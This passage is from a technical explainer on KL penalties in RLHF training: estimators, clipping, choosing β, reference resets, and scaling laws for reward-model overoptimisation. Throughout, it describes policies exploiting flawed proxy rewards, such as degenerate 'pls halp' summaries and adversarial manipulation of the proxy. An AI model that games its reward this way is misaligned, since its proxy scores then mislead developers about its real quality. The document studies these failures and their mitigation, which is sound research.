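| $k_1$ in the reward | 4.6 | −4.6 | Stable, best scores |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.99 | −99 | Stable, lower scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 1 | 1 | Sometimes unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 3.6 | 94 | Partial or complete collapse |

When $k_3$ is in the reward, the penalty is largest for tokens that the policy already produces too rarely, which makes them rarer still. Putting $k_3$ in the loss pushes token probabilities in the right direction, but the multiplier never exceeds 1, however strongly the policy promotes a rare token. Shah and colleagues note that the loss version is equivalent to a forward KL penalty on each token, which restrains the promotion of rare, overrated responses less than reverse KL does.

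Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition maths problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward gave relative improvements of 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions over using $k_3$ in the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the improvements were 16% on maths and 4% on the science questions. In a smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, Liu and colleagues found that training with $k_1$ in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the loss restrained the policy, and $k_2$ kept it closer to the reference policy than $k_3$ did.

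Experimental results with $k_3$ are mixed, even though the algebra counts against it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden spikes in the gradient with $k_3$ and stable training with $k_2$, but it studies diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. Shah and colleagues had stable runs with $k_3$ in the loss throughout.

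Code can compute the wrong gradient even when it uses the right estimator. Each token changes the context for later tokens and so affects their log-ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that some implementations leave out this effect and compute at most part of the gradient. Another error arises when the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy, as they do whenever training reuses a batch. Each response then needs a weight that corrects for the change in its probability. PPO's formula includes this weight when the penalty is in the reward, but Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit it.

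### Clipping the log-ratio

A few sampled responses can have enormous log-ratios, and a single one can dominate a batch. One remedy is to clip the log-ratios at a threshold τ, so that values above τ count as τ and values below −τ count as −τ. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the gap between the objective as measured on a sample and the objective the developer intended. Clipping shrinks the bound's sampling-noise term, which is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, but it also adds a bias of up to β times the average amount clipped off, which more data does not remove.

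Balancing the two gives a rule for τ. With $n$ prompts, $K$ responses to each and a permitted failure probability of δ, the bound is tightest when clipping affects this fraction of responses:

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

For 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 14%. For 10,000 prompts it is 4.4%, so a developer with more data should clip less. Tang and colleagues derive the rule from a worst-case bound on measurement, and a threshold that makes the objective easy to measure may not be a good one for training. Clipping also weakens the penalty on extreme drift, which the penalty is meant to prevent. At τ = 5, a policy that always gave a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model would incur a penalty of 5β instead of 13.8β, and switching to a one-in-a-billion response would not increase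 it.

### Choosing β

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward. The optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

They still found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

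$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \frac{D}{D^*} - 1 \ \text{ (limited to the range from } -0.2 \text{ to } 0.2)$$

Here $D$ is the measured divergence and $D^*$ is the target.

Suppose the target is 8 nats, β is 0.1, and the policy has drifted to 12 nats. The relative error $e$ is 12/8 − 1 = 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the next measurement is 7.2 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1% to 0.101. No single update can change β by more than 2%, so one noisy estimate has little effect, and doubling β takes at least 35 updates. One of the style experiments ran for about 1,950 batches, which left plenty of time for β to adjust.

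A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence, whereas the controller adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target. Using a target makes runs comparable, but someone still has to choose it. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. The widely used TRL library has deleted its controller, and the open-instruct training code uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

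In the best-known search for a good fixed value, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with different coefficients and had raters score their responses from 1 to 7. Scores were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. They used 0.02 for the released results. At that value, the penalty subtracts one point of reward for every 50 nats of KL divergence, compared with one point for every half nat at β = 2.

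Both extremes did badly in the sweep, but it used only one reward model and one training recipe, and the best β may differ for others. The results also depend on more than the optimal policy. At β = 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds under that policy by $e^{50}$, about 5 × 10²¹, which would leave almost no variety. Training stopped after 256,000 episodes, so how far the policy moved also depended on the length of training and the size of each update.

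Raising β also failed to restore lost skills. Reinforcement learning had made InstructGPT worse at some public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β as far as 2, a hundred times their usual value, with the original pretrained model as the reference policy. The declines on both tests persisted, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing ordinary next-token training on web text into the reinforcement learning restored performance.

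### PPO's limit on each update

PPO has its own way of limiting policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. It compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch and removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion (20% in InstructGPT). For the next batch, the updated policy becomes the point of comparison.

Updates that each stay within PPO's limit can add up to a large change. For example, if 25 successive updates each multiply a token's probability by 1.2, it rises from 1% to 95%. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the reference policy, so by the end the penalty is 4.6 nats each time the policy uses the token. PPO's limit keeps a single update on a noisy batch from wrecking the policy, and the KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves from the reference overall.

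### Dropping the penalty or resetting the reference policy

There is less reason to limit total distance when the reward is verifiable, because a check against a known answer works equally well on unfamiliar responses, which a learned reward model does not. Learning to reason at length may also require moving the policy far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues recount that DAPO, a 2025 method for training on verifiable rewards, dropped the penalty to improve performance. Similarly, in maths experiments by Shah and colleagues, stable set-ups scored higher at lower β. Lambert shows a healthy run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0, in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while the divergence rises and then fluctuates.

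The penalty can still stabilise training. Large training runs often generate responses on some machines while other machines update the policy, so the responses come from a version several updates old. Shah and colleagues found that, with delays of 5 to 20 updates, a small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilised runs that were unstable without one, provided it was added as $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss.

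ProRL, another 2025 method, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy. This returns the measured drift to zero, so the policy can move again. Liu and colleagues credit these resets with solving the performance problem that led DAPO to drop the penalty, while keeping long training stable. ProRL uses $k_2$ in the loss, the version Liu and colleagues recommend.

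Training to the optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If a reset makes the resulting policy the new reference, training to the optimum again brings the total factor to $e^{2r/\beta}$, which gives the optimum for half the original β. In the three-response example, training to the optimum at β = 2, resetting once and training again leads to the β = 1 row of the table. After four rounds the policy reaches the β = 0.5 row, where the harmful response has a probability of 0.59. With resets, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far, which is safe only if the reward stays accurate along the way. Even verifiable rewards can be inaccurate, because a program can pass two simple unit tests and still be wrong.

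### Staying close without a penalty

Without the penalty, the policy may still stay closer to the starting model than one would expect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) argue that reinforcement learning on a policy's own responses is biased towards solutions near the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. In a post about the work, Shenfeld and colleagues explain that the policy samples responses that are already likely under it, and each update shifts probability among them according to reward. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards responses it did not generate, which may be very improbable under it.

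Suppose a starting model solves a problem 25% of the time. The closest policy that always solves it keeps the model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the starting model is ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Fine-tuning the model to always give one particular correct solution, which it would have produced one time in a million, achieves the same success rate with a divergence of 13.8 nats. Lambert reports an ablation from the study in which training on the policy's own responses accounted for the whole difference between the methods. Lowering the probability of bad responses, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do, had no discernible effect.

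This closeness can't replace the penalty when the reward is flawed. The bias selects among policies that solve the task equally well, and doesn't limit drift that earns more reward. In the three-response example, the reference policy gives the harmful response once in a hundred samples, which is often enough for training without a penalty to sample it and shift the policy towards it.

In recent open models, the penalty seems to be disappearing from the training of agents that use software tools over many steps. Lambert reports that it was removed from the training of GLM-5 (2026) "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also co-authored TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in the command line. In its tests, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward,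 and the final recipe set β to zero.

In these recipes the more pressing problem is a mismatch between the policy that generated the responses and the policy in training. Delayed updates and small numerical differences between the generation and training software both contribute to it. The TMax runs were stable when the agent took fewer than five turns, and instability increased beyond ten. Developers now exclude from the update any token whose probability differs too much between the two policies. One such method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), measures the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. A change from 0.0001 to 0.0005 has a ratio of 5 but hardly affects what the policy does, while a change from 0.5 to 0.9 has a ratio of only 1.8 but affects it a great deal. Like PPO's limit, these methods compare the policy with a recent version of itself,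 so they don't restrict its total drift from the starting model.

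## What happens as a reward model is optimised harder

With little or no KL penalty, the policy moves far from the reference policy, and its responses improve only while the reward model stays accurate. Stiennon and colleagues tested how long the improvement lasts by asking people which responses they preferred.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained a range of policies against one reward model, using different values of the KL coefficient β, then had raters compare each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the win rate fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

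Policies trained against this reward model drifted much further from the supervised model as β fell, ending 3.8 nats away at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. The most heavily optimised policy was 250 nats away and wrote nearly every summary to the same template. For a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, its summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", described this as "negatively effecting" the lease, contained profanity aimed at the landlord and ended "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still give the rough gist of the post.

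The reward model had little chance to learn that raters would dislike this. Its training comparisons covered summaries written by humans, supervised models and a few optimised policies, and none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from the supervised model it started from.

The same thing happens with cruder proxies. ROUGE, an older automatic metric, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues picked the summary with the best ROUGE score from up to 2,048 samples, quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

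Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns a higher proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer matches what people want.

### Replacing the raters with a larger model

Each point on a curve like this requires many ratings, and fitting a formula takes many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose output served as the gold reward. They took 100,000 pairs of responses, marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,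 on 90% of the pairs. These smaller models supplied the proxy reward. Scoring a response with the gold model costs almost nothing, so the researchers could track the gold reward throughout optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to have a standard deviation of 1.

They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n. In almost every PPO run they set β to zero, because the KL penalty had widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Best-of-n involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

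One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the top-scoring response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and only the average over many prompts forms a smooth curve. The gold model also scored the pothole response above "A sponge", which few people would do.

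### How far best-of-n moves

Best-of-n is convenient to study because its divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

We can derive the formula by describing each response by $u$, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The log-ratio between the two distributions is therefore $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. The average of $\ln u$ for the best draw is −1/n, which gives the formula.

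The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, which fails if the reference policy often repeats itself. If it gives only two responses, each half the time, no policy restricted to them can be more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, away, but the formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound that takes account of this, by averaging the following quantity over the chosen responses, where ε is a response's probability under the reference policy:

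$$\ln \frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

In the two-response example, the bound gives the correct limit of 0.69. For very rare responses it gives about ln n, which is too high by (n − 1)/n, so the usual formula is better. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the usual formula is accurate for them.

The divergence grows slowly with n, from 1.4 nats at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

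### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues express the gold reward in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root grows roughly in proportion to the change, as a distance would. In the yes-or-no example, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a divergence of 0.005 nats, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 0.020, four times as much for twice the change.

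Two formulas fitted the average gold reward, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $a$ means more gain from the same distance, and a larger $b$ means the gain runs out sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, where the divergence is $a^2/4b^2$ and the gold reward is $a^2/4b$. (The peak's position is $a/2b$, though a chart caption in the paper gives this as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

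Take best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Four samples give 64% of the maximum gain and 16 give 90%, but increasing the number from 147 to 60,000 loses a third of that maximum.

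Coefficients for one method can't be used for the other. In the reinforcement learning formula, a = 1 and b = 0.25 would put the peak at 403 nats, with a gold reward of 5. Using a = 0.52 and b = 0.2 instead would give a peak about as high as in the table, at about 25 nats.

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, whatever the coefficients. At half the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n has 91% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning has 95%. At twice the peak's divergence, the figures are 83% and 92%. A developer who doesn't know exactly where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping at half its divergence than by continuing to twice it. The gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

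Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, so it probably fails very close to the reference policy. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) would make the slope finite, but that version extrapolated considerably worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method, so a developer can't use these laws to calculate the gold reward from the proxy reward.

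### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can be optimised further before the true reward starts to fall. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted every size and only $b$ fell as the reward model grew. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, a small fall has a large effect. In the example with $a = 0.52$, lowering $b$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 25 nats to 44 and raises the maximum gain by 20%.

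Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Averaged over reward-model sizes, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, against 0.693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many training steps as four passes through 2,000, reduced the loss to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, even if one is small and trained on plenty of data and the other is large and trained on less.

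Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation, given that a larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's mistakes faster. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. They suggest, citing the Bayesian reading of RLHF, that a larger policy may just be a better prior. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both policies are small by 2026 standards.

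### Why reinforcement learning uses more nats

Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that when summaries from the two methods had the same average reward-model score, raters judged them about equally good, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. Choosing the best of 512 summaries gave a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the supervised model, compared with 19 nats for PPO at β = 0.05 with the same reward model.

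Best-of-n changes only how often each response appears, according to its rank, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to reward. For example, if a policy drifts from using "big" and "large" equally often to using "large" 90% of the time, each such choice adds 0.37 nats. Ten of them in a response add 3.7 nats, even if neither the proxy nor the gold reward changes.

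A divergence of 10 nats therefore represents much more optimisation with best-of-n than with PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but peaked at a higher gold reward.

### Selecting noise and leaving the training data

Proxy and gold reward can diverge in different ways, only some of which make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues distinguish these using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's (2018) classification of Goodhart effects.

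Regressional Goodhart is the selection of noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random error. A response with a very high proxy score is then probably both good and lucky. If both parts follow bell curves centred on zero, the average gold reward at a given proxy score is

$$\text{proxy score} \times \frac{\text{variance of gold}}{\text{variance of gold} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

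If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds, and responses with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold reward of 2. Optimisation raises the average gold reward by a third less than it raises the proxy score, but never lowers it, because a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the policy produces responses outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the point where extra length improves them. The gold reward can then fall without limit. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $b$ term to this, and interpret the fact that $b$ falls smoothly as reward models get larger as a gain in robustness. They attribute the gap between $a$ and the steeper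 slope of the proxy reward to noise. If they are right, new comparisons of the policy's current responses reduce the loss from $b$ but not the loss from noise.

The division is plausible, but nobody measured its two parts separately. The proof that noise can't cause a decline assumes that the gold reward is normally distributed and that the noise is either normally distributed or very small. With other kinds of noise, the gold reward might fall even if the policy stayed within the training range.

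The other two categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, a feature of an answer and its quality share a cause. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In the experiments, this effect would look much like noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their laws might not hold for more capable ones.

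Their gold labels also leave out judgement error, and the paper names this as its main limitation.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality also rises and then falls under direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that targets a fixed margin, and SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. They used GPT-4 instead of human raters to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

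Win rates generally rose and then fell as the penalty β shrank and the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, even though they were still training on genuine preference ratings. Models trained with IPO diverged less at a given β, and the largest of them showed little or no decline. The smallest model diverged furthest and began to decline almost at once.

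Policy size mattered here, although it had made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In these methods the policy is its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues found to help.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the DPO loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data holds two ratings, one for A over B and the other for B over A. The loss depends only on how training changes the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is smallest when that ratio does not change. The loss is the same whether A and B share all the probability or almost none of it, so the rest can go to C, which no rater has seen. When the researchers trained a small network on a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods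 moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show whether the reinforcement learning or best-of-n formula is more accurate.

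### Peaks and plateaus

Recent experiments have found the same rise and fall in the gold score with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking a response, and tests them on different questions. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

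The gold reward doesn't always fall, however. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain from reinforcement learning was not matched by a gain in gold reward, yet the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. Lambert describes a similar result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference ratings in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

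An error in the reward model is therefore not enough to produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are always wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n with it never does harm. The effect of an error depends on whether it favours the responses that optimisation selects. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods such as best-of-n, in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

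Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. The plateaus suggest a narrower claim, that the proxy reward eventually overstates the policy's quality but further training makes the policy worse only in some cases.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the amount of preference data should affect the amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

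$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

They prove it for a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. Under any policy that meets the budget, the gain is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K would limit the gain in reward even if the reward were known perfectly. Moving a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ up by $g$, without changing its width, produces a KL divergence of $g^2/2s^2$ nats, so K nats allow a gain of $s\sqrt{2K}$. At 4 nats, that is 2.8 standard deviations.

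M limits the gain because the comparisons carry no information about responses they don't include. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, so even someone who could identify the best of those 2pM responses would gain only about $s\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$. The proof also shows how to come close to this limit by comparing every pair from a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. This ranks the whole set, and picking the top relevant response achieves a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when M and K are large.

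The KL budget K should grow as ln M, where M is the number of relevant comparisons, so each doubling of M supports only 0.69 more nats. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The gain also grows very slowly with more data. Doubling it requires quadrupling ln M, so a developer with 600 relevant comparisons would need about 600⁴, or 130 billion.

The rule gives the growth of the KL budget but not its initial size, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The rule is also hard to apply to PPO, because PPO uses nats on changes that don't affect the reward. A developer who limited PPO to the budget that suits best-of-n would probably stop training too early.

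The formula levels off once K passes ln M, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, because the reward models differ. In the proof, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that no comparison covers gets the average score. With such a proxy, the expected gold reward always equals the expected proxy reward, and a larger budget can't reduce it. Limited data alone therefore produces a plateau. The gold reward declines only if the reward model gives high scores to some responses without good evidence, as the summarisation reward model did with the "pls halp" summaries.

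To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot comparison site, which gave 300 pairs per prompt, and varied the training set from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they then recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or 8 nats. The table shows how well four growth patterns fit the results, as R², where 1 is a perfect fit:

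| Gain grows with | 0.6B proxy | 0.6B proxy, noisy labels | 1.7B proxy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.511 |

The results clearly exclude growth in proportion to M or √M, but √(ln M) and ln M are hard to distinguish over this range with ten data points per fit. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted better for the two larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.972 for the 4-billion one. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the formula for the optimal policy, reweighting the 8,192 samples by the exponential of their proxy scores. It held even though the gold scores they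 examined for four prompts didn't follow the bell curve that the proof assumes.

The researchers in this study used no human raters and didn't train a policy. They simulated disagreement between raters by drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so close pairs were often labelled the wrong way round. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the trend remained, with a somewhat looser fit. Independent errors of this kind largely cancel out as comparisons accumulate. An error that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers, would not cancel out, and the reward model would learn it more reliably from a larger dataset.

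## Where the KL penalty fails to protect

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, but in one series they varied β, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalised policy had no advantage over an unpenalised one at the same KL divergence. This suggests that the penalty did not steer the policy towards better responses. A larger β just made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping an unpenalised run early would.

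### The penalty as early stopping

This result is compatible with the InstructGPT sweep, in which an intermediate β was clearly best, because β determines where on the gold reward curve training ends but does not raise the curve. Under the formula for gold reward in reinforcement learning, with a = 0.52 and b = 0.2, the reward peaks at about 25 nats. If runs with a strong penalty, a moderate penalty and no penalty end at 1, 25 and 100 nats, their gold rewards are 0.52, 0.99 and 0.59, so the moderate penalty does best. But all three runs lie on the same curve, and the unpenalised run would also have scored 0.99 if the developer had stopped it at 25 nats.

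Choosing β therefore requires a measure of quality other than the proxy reward, such as fresh ratings, just as choosing when to stop training does. The penalty is more convenient than early stopping because the policy settles near one distance from the reference policy, so nobody has to stop training at the right moment.

Penalised policies earned more proxy reward at a given KL divergence. Theory predicts this, because π\* earns the most proxy reward possible at its divergence, while some of unpenalised PPO's divergence comes from changes unrelated to reward. The extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper on the risks of predictive models, accepts that explicit penalties change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold, but points out that a higher proxy reward means the penalised policy is a different policy. Two policies with the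 same average gold reward may still generalise differently.

Gao and colleagues also warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO limits the size of each update, which also slows drift from the reference policy, so even their runs without a KL penalty were partly restrained. They don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did.

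### Later tests

Lambert claims the opposite in the RLHF textbook, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, though it requires more training steps. Most later experiments support Gao and colleagues more than Lambert, but few compare policies at exactly the same KL distance.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Policies trained against small judges that scored without first reasoning earned higher and higher scores from those judges while their gold scores fell. The researchers omitted the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

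In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), gold reward rose steadily under KL penalties of several strengths only while the policy stayed close to the reference. A rival method, which discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data, avoided overoptimisation at larger distances. The paper attributes this to the shape of the region where the reward model is reliable, which is not a ball around the reference policy. A distance limit tight enough to stay inside that region in every direction also excludes good responses that the reward model could still score accurately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar view from a sweep of β on a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but left it less room to explore, because the penalty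 controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with nine methods, none of which included a KL penalty. Three methods that altered the reward in different ways reached their best gold reward at almost the same divergence, 32 to 33 nats, but those rewards were 0.79, 0.94 and 1.43. The direction in which the policy moves can therefore matter a lot, and the finding that gold reward depends only on KL divergence holds at most for one reward and one algorithm at a time. The behaviour-supported method peaked at 0.96, against 1.20 for plain PPO, which is worse than its own paper would suggest.

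The path training takes to a given KL distance may also matter. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that periodically resetting the reference policy worked better than a fixed penalty. If training always reached the optimum, a reset would only be another way of lowering β. They argue that resets lead to policies around which the reward changes less sharply, and that the reward model is more accurate for such policies. The early-stopping account doesn't include such an effect.

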